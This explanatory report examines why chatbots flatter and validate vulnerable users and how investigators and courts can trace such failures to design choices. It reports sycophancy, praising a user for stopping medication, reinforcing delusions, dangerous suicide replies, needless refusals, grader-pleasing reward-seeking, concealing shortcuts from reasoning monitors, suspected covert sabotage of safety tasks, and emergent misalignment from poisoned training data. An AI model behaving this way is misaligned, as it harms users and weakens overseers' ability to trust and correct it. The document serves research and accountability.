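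### How a user's emotions affect the reply

Tests can also miss sycophancy if the simulated user never mentions feeling lonely or upset. Li and colleagues gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as someone else's story and then as the user's own. In the second version, the models withheld 27.7% to 46.3% of the critical judgements they had made about the same actions in the first.

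The researchers then added a note saying how the user had been feeling. Averaged across the models, the share of withheld criticism rose by a further 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed one and 7.8 even for a joyful one, so the man's news that he feels well again might also soften a chatbot's response. In a separate set of posts stating opinions, the models often avoided taking any position, especially if the user was unhappy. Such a reply can look balanced but omit a warning the user needs.

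This experiment covered single replies from models that were mostly released by 2025. Tang and colleagues' longer conversations suggest a similar pattern in newer models. The model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns in which the user appealed to emotion, compared with 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so differences in when it used them may explain part of the gap.

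People in distress often tell a chatbot how they feel and talk with it at length. A launch test of short, neutral questions would therefore leave out the conditions in which they are most likely to get a bad reply.

### Warnings before the 2025 cases

OpenAI had evidence about vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether to let Replika use the model, and some said adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable,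 it was foreseen."

A researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI still hadn't finished its own test when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in 2023, the chatbot made threatening comments in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The episode led people at OpenAI to discuss how misaligned models might manipulate people.

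After its remarks on emotional reliance in 2024, OpenAI studied the issue in a month-long trial with MIT that autumn. The researchers reported in March 2025 that the heaviest users fared worst. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The company did not adopt the break nudges until months later, after reports of severe harm.

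Also in March, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from users who said ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company could not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

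Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went into hospital. These are cases that reporters found, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are. They also don't show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

### Dating the evidence, the test, the fix and the harm

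To find out whether a developer knew about a failure and left it unfixed, an investigator can establish when the developer first had evidence of the failure, first tested for it and first introduced a fix, and when the harm occurred.

| When the harm occurred | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Before there was any evidence | The failure was unknown, though the developer may have avoided looking |
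| After the first evidence but before a test | The developer had a warning but had not measured the problem |
| After a test but before a fix | The developer knew about the failure and had not fixed it |
| After a fix | The fix was incomplete or did not work |

Evidence that a failure was already known has to match that failure. Krueger's tests showed that a 2020 model could give dangerous replies, but they could not show that GPT-4o would do so after safety training. Anthropic's test shows that a company could measure sycophancy by 2022, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had measured it in its own models.

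The public record gives these dates for four weaknesses.

| Weakness | First evidence | First test | First fix at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies about suicide | 2020 | 2020 | Early 2023, according to OpenAI |
| Sycophancy | 2021 warning | 2022, at Anthropic | April 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | 2020, among Replika's users | Autumn 2024 | August 2025, with GPT-5 |
| Unsafe replies in long conversations | 2023, with Bing | No public date for OpenAI | By October 2025 |

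When Adam Raine died in April 2025, OpenAI had studied emotional reliance but had not yet fixed it, and its existing training on suicide had not prevented the replies described in the lawsuit. OpenAI said in August that it had "learned over time" about long conversations, but it did not say when it first found that they weakened its safeguards on self-harm. That date matters most, because if OpenAI had test results before April, it left a known danger in place. If it had only the Bing episode to go on, the failure was foreseeable but unmeasured. What OpenAI knew about its models is a separate question from what its systems flagged in Raine's own messages.

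The next step is to work out how much a fix would have required. A break reminder is a small change to the product, and the developer could have tried one without being certain about the MIT trial. Testing long conversations also takes little computing. Replaying 1,000 conversations of 100 turns takes 100,000 replies, which is very few for a service with 800 million weekly users.

Improving the model was harder, but much of the work moved quickly once it had become a priority. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders rated 27% of responses from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as acceptable, compared with 92% from the October version. OpenAI may have tuned the October version to the definitions the graders used, but clinicians who reviewed mental health responses also found 39% fewer undesirable ones from that version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's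 *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after its August statement, set out a 120-day programme that included sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

Fixes need their own tests. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose children may be at risk, but Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists how often the alerts fail to go out as an unanswered question. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported such failures. The same month, Common Sense Media found that the teen product failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Any later harm from a missed alert would come after a public warning that the fix was unreliable.

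In the medication case, the investigator would look for the first complaint or test in which a chatbot praised someone for abandoning treatment. A general warning about sycophancy would not be enough. In August 2025, OpenAI described a similar failure, in which a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could "subtly reinforce it". After that date, OpenAI could not credibly claim that it had not foreseen a similar response to signs of mania.

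### Hindsight, privacy and harm to other users

Developers can argue, with some justification, that a chatbot has countless possible failures and that the one that mattered is clear only in hindsight. ChatGPT convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and no test team would have thought to test for that. Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

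A fair check is to reconstruct the company's list of open concerns from before the harm and ask people who don't know what happened to rank them by severity and by how many users they could affect. If the concern ranks near the top, the company has a weak argument that its importance was clear only in hindsight. Suicide would surely rank high, and OpenAI's staff had tested for dangerous replies about it in 2020. The hindsight argument is more persuasive for delusions about mathematics, although the general tendency behind them, agreeing with whatever the user believes, had been a documented problem for years.

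Developers also no longer have to imagine every failure in advance. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for problems across millions of conversations, including some that users did not seem to notice. It had a simpler version of this by March 2025, when it published the automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions for signs of emotional engagement. The lack of a search for distress that spring therefore reflected OpenAI's priorities more than the limits of its technology.

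Privacy is a stronger objection. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so almost nine in ten flags would be false. Sending the police to everyone flagged would be a disaster, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. Human review is also limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

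The objection is much weaker against fixes that stay inside the conversation. A mistaken flag that leads to a gentler reply does the user little harm, and nobody has to read anything to send a break reminder. The safety summaries fall in between, because OpenAI has to store sensitive notes. It says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

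Some fixes do make the chatbot worse for other people. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But it also became colder, failing 15.5% of scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged the user's feelings and choices, up from 0.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate in these scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut Astra's sycophancy rate to 8.2% without making it colder. The researchers tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, a developer that rejects one fix because it makes the chatbot cold should be able to show that it tried a better one.

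## Telling a design cause from behaviour that emerged unplanned

A harmful response can have a design cause even if nobody planned it. A developer who accepts all of this evidence may still reply that the response was a surprise, which no reward was meant to encourage and no rule allowed. That is sometimes true. Researchers have trained models to do one thing and found them doing something quite different, and models can also pick up bad habits from the text they first learn from. Even then, an investigator has to find out which part of training produced the response and whether a different choice would have prevented it.

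### Narrow training with broad effects

The best support for the rival explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained only code.

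Training on advice much like the reply in the medication case can have the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on sound advice in the same fields. A developer who let careless medical answers into its SFT examples could therefore get a chatbot that also misbehaves on topics unrelated to medicine.

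Vetter and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a theme. The harmful advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and characters that ignore safety rules, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. When the team strengthened one of these features in an aligned Gemma model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in the opposite direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from some misaligned models to about 1%.

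The features existed before the harmful training, which suggests that the training brought out characters the models had already learned from text. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

Internet text is only part of the explanation, though. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion posts. Training on this human-written text did not reliably misalign the models. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages produced misaligned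 answers up to 10.4% of the time, with fewer incoherent ones. Pairs based on random pages gave 4.0% in the same model with the same settings. Both the content and the way a model rewrote it as training examples seem to have mattered, and developers choose which examples to train on.

Some of the evidence is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice, then tried to repair it with safe advice. The repair seemed to take only 40 examples and to protect the model against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment still occurred after this correction, but the repair result depended on answer length, so it is a poor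 guide to how a commercial chatbot will behave.

Real training data also contains far more good examples than bad ones, and Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can hide the problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model showed no misalignment on ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard tests, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding task. A chatbot with a few reckless replies about medication in its training data might likewise pass a general test and fail mainly in conversations like the man's.

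These experiments give developers good grounds to deny that they intended the harmful behaviour. Before 2025, few people would have expected training a model on insecure code to make it praise Nazis. But the experiments still point to a design cause, the choice of training data, because models trained on sound data did not develop the behaviour. Developers who train a model on careless medical advice today have also been warned of the risk.

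### Were the base models already sycophantic?

If a model learns sycophancy from ordinary text, post-training may only preserve it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor reduced this. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist got a very different result after running one of their tests on OpenAI's base models for the 2023 post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after the models learned to follow instructions.

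Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that such studies had measured two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim that appears alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is caving, where a model gives up an answer it has already stated because the user objects. The team used multiple-choice questions to test both in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants.

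They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if

$$\text{push} \ge \ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

where the probabilities are those before the suggestion, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead on the right-hand side. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.25. After post-training the figures are 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 can change the first model's answer but not the second's, although the user's claim has the same pull on both. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the models' leads by about two to twenty. A finished chatbot may therefore change its answer less often than its base model without giving any less weight to what the user wants to hear.

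By this measure, deference comes from pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Every base model gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the finished models ranked the claims as their base models did in 196 of 200 cases.

Models' tendency to give in when users disagree comes mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The effect was stronger when the user named a wrong answer. Post-trained models adopted the wrong answer in 12% to 52% of cases when the user included it with the question, but in 61% to 100% when the user gave it in reply to the model's correct answer. Several models adopted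 it almost as readily when they had been nearly certain of their own answer, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

To find out which part of post-training matters, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. On average, sycophancy was already near its peak by the end of SFT. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.

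| Type of sycophancy | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validating the user in personal matters | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

For opinions, a score of 50% would be neutral. The score in that row rose most in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is meant to reward answers that a program can check rather than answers that people like.

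These results are hard to reconcile with those of Blank and colleagues, who found that preference training nearly tripled OLMo 3's rate of caving, but the tests differed a great deal. Yang and colleagues challenged each answer with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in on most questions after SFT, which may have left less room for preference training to show an effect. Yao and colleagues found that the pattern also varies between training recipes. In an older version of OLMo, caving increased at every stage, while in Tülu 3 it was worst after SFT and preference training reduced it. Sharma and colleagues had already found mixed effects within one large model, where reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy and had no clear effect on another.

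The disagreement affects who is responsible. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to people's preference for agreement, which preference training can amplify. Yang and colleagues reply that if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters more than preference training, the developer's choice of training data is more to blame than the public's taste. They do not fully separate these two causes, because much of the SFT data was written by frontier models that had already gone through preference training. Users' taste for flattery could therefore reach a new model through the examples it imitates.

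The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of this evidence covers the private training methods used for commercial chatbots. Inheritance from training text alone also cannot explain why a chatbot becomes more sycophantic between two versions built on the same base model. Post-training or the layers around the model are more likely causes of such a sudden change.

### What each cause predicts

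The table applies six possible causes to the medication case. One of them, the neglected weakness, can occur alongside any of the other five, because it concerns what the developer knew rather than how the response arose.

| Possible cause | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval reward | Applause grows during reinforcement learning, scores higher than matched cautious replies, and declines if the developer retrains without that reward | Applause was just as common before that stage |
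| Loosened refusal threshold | Cautions decline on many risky topics soon after a change in rules, labels or filters | The chatbot is still overcautious about vitamins |
| Neglected weakness | Older versions or earlier tests show the same failure in the same conditions, such as long conversations | No earlier version or test shows it |
| Unplanned generalisation | Applause appears after training on something else and declines if the developer removes that training | Examples or rewards that directly favour applause account for the whole increase |
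| Inheritance from training text | The base model already tends to continue the conversation with applause | The base model rarely applauds in the same conversation |
| Steering by the user | Applause disappears when the investigator deletes the man's request for support, and other chatbots yield to the same request | Applause continues in new chats without the request |

The first test is to swap the prompt and the memory, because this takes little effort and can show whether the user steered the response. Identifying the remaining causes requires testing the training itself.

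An investigator can compare training stages by giving the same conversation to the base model and to the version saved after each later stage. Commercial developers rarely release these versions, but anyone can download them for a few open models. Leaving out a stage can reverse the conclusion. SmolLM3's base model abandoned correct answers 65.9% of the time. Further training on selected text cut the rate to 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled it to 53.4%. Comparing only the base and SFT versions would wrongly suggest that SFT lowered the rate.

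Base models are also hard to test because they may respond to a question by inventing another one instead of answering. Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent replies, and Yao and colleagues excluded one base model from the conversation test because it stopped giving usable answers.

An investigator can score matched responses, with and without applause, under each reward. If the applauding response scores higher, training favours applause. The test requires every reward model, the weights and the prompts used in training, so usually only the developer can run it. If the scores are equal, the reward did not favour applause directly, but the model could still have carried the habit over from something else that the reward did favour.

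*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from a strange reply, finds training examples with similar replies, and looks for a feature that their prompts share. The paper applies it to Tülu 3, whose developers have released the training data. When a question about language was worded very formally, the model sometimes answered with computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset, so the model had apparently learned to treat formal English as a request for code.

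Yang and colleagues searched training data for sycophancy by measuring how strongly each example activated a model's internal signal for agreeing with the user. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference examples activated it to a similar degree in two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets, and SFT datasets about personas tended to score high.

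Counting examples can be misleading because preference training teaches a model the difference between two responses. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred responses activated the signal more than the rejected ones did in all three models. Searching for sycophantic text would also have missed the source of OLMo 3's caving, because no single pair in its preference data looked sycophantic.

Searching the training data can find examples that correlate with a behaviour, and retraining the model without them, called ablation, tests whether they cause it. Murray and colleagues did both to study why Tülu 3 denied true facts, such as when it told a user that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The training data included about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. These examples came from a set of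 about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic and more willing to contradict users when necessary.

The team varied the number of these corrections in the training data, and the number of examples that accepted true claims. Removing corrections or adding more of those examples made the model deny fewer true facts. Removing the rest of the larger set also helped, so separate parts of the data had combined to produce the problem. A remedy for sycophancy had unintentionally caused the opposite mistake of denying true facts.

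Ablation requires the training data, the training code and enough computing power to retrain the model. Outsiders can do it with small open models, but only the developer can do it with a commercial chatbot.

Anyone with ordinary access can give the same conversation to several companies' chatbots. If only one applauds the user, something its developer did is probably the cause. If all of them do, a shared source is plausible. That source could be internet text, but it could also be text written by one another's models, which developers also train on.

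Differences between one company's models can be as informative as differences between companies. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for needless refusals. All 75 prompts it produced for Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to a needless refusal, but only 1% of those it produced for Claude Opus 4.5 did. The search looks for failures, so these are not rates in everyday use, but they suggest that Anthropic's general approach did not make needless refusals unavoidable.

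Comparisons can also show that a better design was possible. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the finished versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral adopted a user's wrong answer almost every time, even when they had been nearly certain of the right one. Qwen2.5 did so about a quarter of the time. All three have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the better result did not require a larger model.

### How a reward for nerdiness spread goblins

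OpenAI, which had full access, used these tests to investigate its models' goblin metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it developed much as a harmful one could. According to OpenAI's account from April 2026, users complained that GPT-5.1, released the previous November, was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked it to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

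After GPT-5.4 produced a larger increase, OpenAI traced most of the mentions to the "Nerdy" personality. With 66.7% of the mentions in 2.5% of the responses, its rate relative to the rest of ChatGPT was

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

If the models had just picked up a trend from the internet, mentions of goblins should have been spread more evenly. But the difference could have come from either the personality's system prompt, which called for playful language, or its training.

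OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. According to the company, the model learned a habit in one setting and carried it into others. Some of its responses then became SFT examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

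If OpenAI's explanation is right, the reward was a design cause, because the company chose to reward a playful style. The effect was unplanned, because nobody wanted more mentions of goblins, especially in responses to people who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. The effects of rewarding a supportive personality could spread in the same way. A developer might reward encouragement only in conversations about exercise, and the chatbot might then praise a man's decision to stop taking his medication. Praise would be harder to trace than mentions of goblins, because no single word identifies it.

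OpenAI tested some links in this chain more thoroughly than others.

| Link | Evidence | Result of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favoured creature words | Scores for responses to the same tasks | None needed, because OpenAI measured the scores directly |
| The reward made the habit more common | Mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt | None reported |
| The habit spread to other responses | Mentions rose by a similar proportion without the prompt | None reported |
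| Reused responses reinforced the habit | Creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | None reported |
| The Nerdy option produced many of the mentions that users saw | Two-thirds of mentions came from 2.5% of responses | Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the option in March 2026 |

Retiring the Nerdy option changed the product but did not remove the reward's effects from the model. If former Nerdy users then got ordinary responses, mentions would fall by about two-thirds whatever had caused the habit in training. To test whether the reward caused it, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the reward, and it has not reported doing so.

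Outsiders may not be able to settle the matter from later models either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. If the goblins disappear, outsiders will not know which change was responsible. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company dealt with this known but trivial failure mode in Codex, a coding tool, by adding an instruction not to mention goblins.

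### When the cause is hard to find

An unplanned effect can have a simple cause in how a model was trained. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too, the model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Nobody would have wanted that effect, but it would follow from a training setup that the developer could have designed differently. After finding the mistake, the developer could retrain the model without it and see whether the concealment went away.

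Investigators cannot trace the cause of a behaviour that nobody has measured, and sometimes it is hard to establish even that the behaviour exists. Transformer reported in September 2026 that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". One employee's worry does not establish that Astra sabotaged the tasks.

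Even if tests confirmed such behaviour, its cause might remain unknown. The behaviour could be an unplanned generalisation, but a developer's failure to find a cause is not evidence that the developer's choices weren't responsible.

### Where the tests fail

Ablation can miss a real cause if another cause would have had nearly the same effect on its own. Suppose a chatbot applauds the man's plan in 2% of runs if neither its SFT data nor its reward favours applause, in 9% if either one does, and in 10% if both do. Removing only the SFT data that favours applause lowers the rate from 10% to 9%, and so does removing only the reward for it. A developer that tested them one at a time could report that neither mattered much, although together they raised the rate fivefold.

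Testing every combination avoids this mistake but quickly becomes impractical. Ten changes to a training recipe allow 1,024 combinations. Each version may also need several training runs, because the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six models for each mixture of good and bad examples, which is practical for a short final stage of training but not for training a whole commercial model. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat pre-training with the suspicious web pages removed, so they do not know whether those pages taught the models the harmful features. Murray and colleagues did not repeat the full reinforcement learning stage in their ablations, and found early signs that this stage can weaken or strengthen habits learned in SFT.

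Researchers can avoid some retraining by suppressing a feature inside the model, but training may compensate for the suppression. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt on a feature linked to misaligned personas. Removing the feature during a limited form of fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random feature left them at 4.4%. In fuller fine-tuning, however, pushing the model away from the feature raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because training overcompensated. An investigator who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the feature had been preventing misaligned answers.

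Another substitute is to change what a model believes about its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, wanted to know whether models do what they think a grader will reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The team then measured

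$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Across several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The later model's honesty also depended more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means.

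Reinforcement learning can therefore contribute to a harmful response even if no reward favours it, by teaching the model to look for whatever a grader seems to reward. This habit also makes good test results less reassuring, because a model may behave well only when it treats a prompt as a graded test of good behaviour. The method requires the ability to fine-tune the model and access to its saved versions. It measures a general tendency, so it cannot show why a chatbot praised one man's plan.

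Asking the chatbot why it replied as it did is the easiest test, but also the weakest. A model has no record of the examples and rewards that shaped it. Its explanation is also generated text, and may depend on how the question is worded. In an example from Murray and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model evidently had the right sum, but its reply would not have led an investigator to the training data that probably taught it to contradict people.

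A model's written reasoning can offer clues, such as a discussion of what a grader will reward, but Højmark and colleagues note that it often does not match what the model then does. Training could also make the reasoning less informative, for example if a misapplied penalty trained the model not to mention its shortcuts. If the man asked his chatbot why it had praised his plan, it could write a convincing account of any of the six causes in the table. It might say that he had asked for support, that it had learned to please people or that it had misjudged the risk, but an investigator would still have to test each explanation.

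## What company records and court cases can prove

Many of the tests that could identify a design cause require saved models, training data and reward scores that only the developer has. A lawsuit or a regulator's order can force the developer to hand them over. But a court uses these records differently than a scientist would, because it has to decide whether a company should pay for one person's harm, based on whatever evidence the two sides produce.

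### Which records answer which question

| Question | Most useful records | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did a design choice make the response more likely? | Training configurations, reward weights, saved versions of the model, results of A/B tests and ablations | Whether the response harmed this user |
| Did the developer know? | Staff messages, test reports, users' complaints, records of launch reviews | Whether the failure they describe is the one that occurred |
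| Was there a workable alternative? | Versions and fixes the developer rejected, with their test results and costs | Whether the alternative would have prevented this response |
| What happened to this user? | Transcript, memory, model version, system prompt, filter logs | Why the model replied as it did |

Staff messages can be evidence of a company's motive without showing that a reward changed the chatbot's behavior. For example, a manager at the company behind the medication chatbot might have written that warmer replies would bring people back, but the reward for warmth might still have had no effect on how often the chatbot applauded. Similarly, a configuration file that gives the reward weights but not the scales of the scores can't show how much each score affected the total reward.

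Saved versions of the model are usually the best evidence of cause, because experts can test them directly. Rejected versions, such as those of OpenAI's April 2025 update, can also show what the company could have released instead.

### How plaintiffs obtain records

Users can save their own transcripts, but plaintiffs rely on discovery to get a company's records. In this part of a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The company can object that a request is irrelevant, too burdensome or a threat to trade secrets or other users' privacy, and a judge rules on the objection. Judges often let lawyers and experts read sensitive material on condition that they don't publish it.

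Plaintiffs can get chat logs quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The judge ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within eight days of when she filed suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

In copyright litigation, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of that size would contain about 2,000 examples, enough to estimate the rate precisely.

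Development records can be harder to get. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* describes another copyright case, in which authors asked a judge to make OpenAI produce documents about models still in development. OpenAI argued that this would be burdensome and that the documents were irrelevant. People harmed by a chatbot would have a better answer to the relevance objection, because they need to prove that a safer alternative existed, and a version the company rejected may be one.

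Plaintiffs also need to ask for the model itself before the company discards it. California's discovery rules cover testing as well as copying, so an expert could ask to run the original GPT-4o with the user's stored memory and the system prompt in use at the time. OpenAI has closed public access to the version that matched ChatGPT, but it may still have its own copy.

### California's two tests of a defective design

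Most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are in California. The state's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a product's design is defective if it fails either of two tests. A product fails the consumer expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the risk-benefit test if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits.

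Consumer expectations work best for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Drivers know that brakes should not fail at a traffic light, but people may disagree about what a chatbot should notice. The man with the pills could argue that nobody expects a product to congratulate them on a dangerous decision. The developer could reply that ordinary users do not expect medical supervision from a chatbot when they have not asked it for advice.

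Under the risk-benefit test, the jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost and what users would have lost under it. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps plaintiffs, because the company holds most of the evidence. A developer that raised its refusal threshold would need figures showing how many needless refusals the change prevented and how many dangerous replies it added.

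California also lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases, who don't have to prove carelessness, use a company's later safety improvements as evidence of a defect. OpenAI's changes after the summer of 2025 could therefore help show that a safer design was possible, though the company could respond that it didn't know how to build one before then.

### Legal causation and scientific proof

The plaintiff must also prove that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. The defect can be one cause among several, as long as it was more than a remote or trivial one. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

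Suppose a training change raised the rate of applause in the man's conversation from $p_0 = 3\%$ to $p_1 = 9\%$. If the change never prevented applause that would otherwise have occurred, the probability that it caused a particular applauding reply is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1} = \frac{9 - 3}{9} \approx 67\%$$

The probability that the change caused a particular applauding reply exceeds one half only if the change more than doubled the rate of such replies. In a 1995 case about birth defects, a federal appeals court applying California law looked for evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk. A scientist asking whether a change has any effect could accept a much smaller increase. With a large enough sample, an increase from 3% to 3.5% would be convincing, although the change would account for only one applauding reply in seven.

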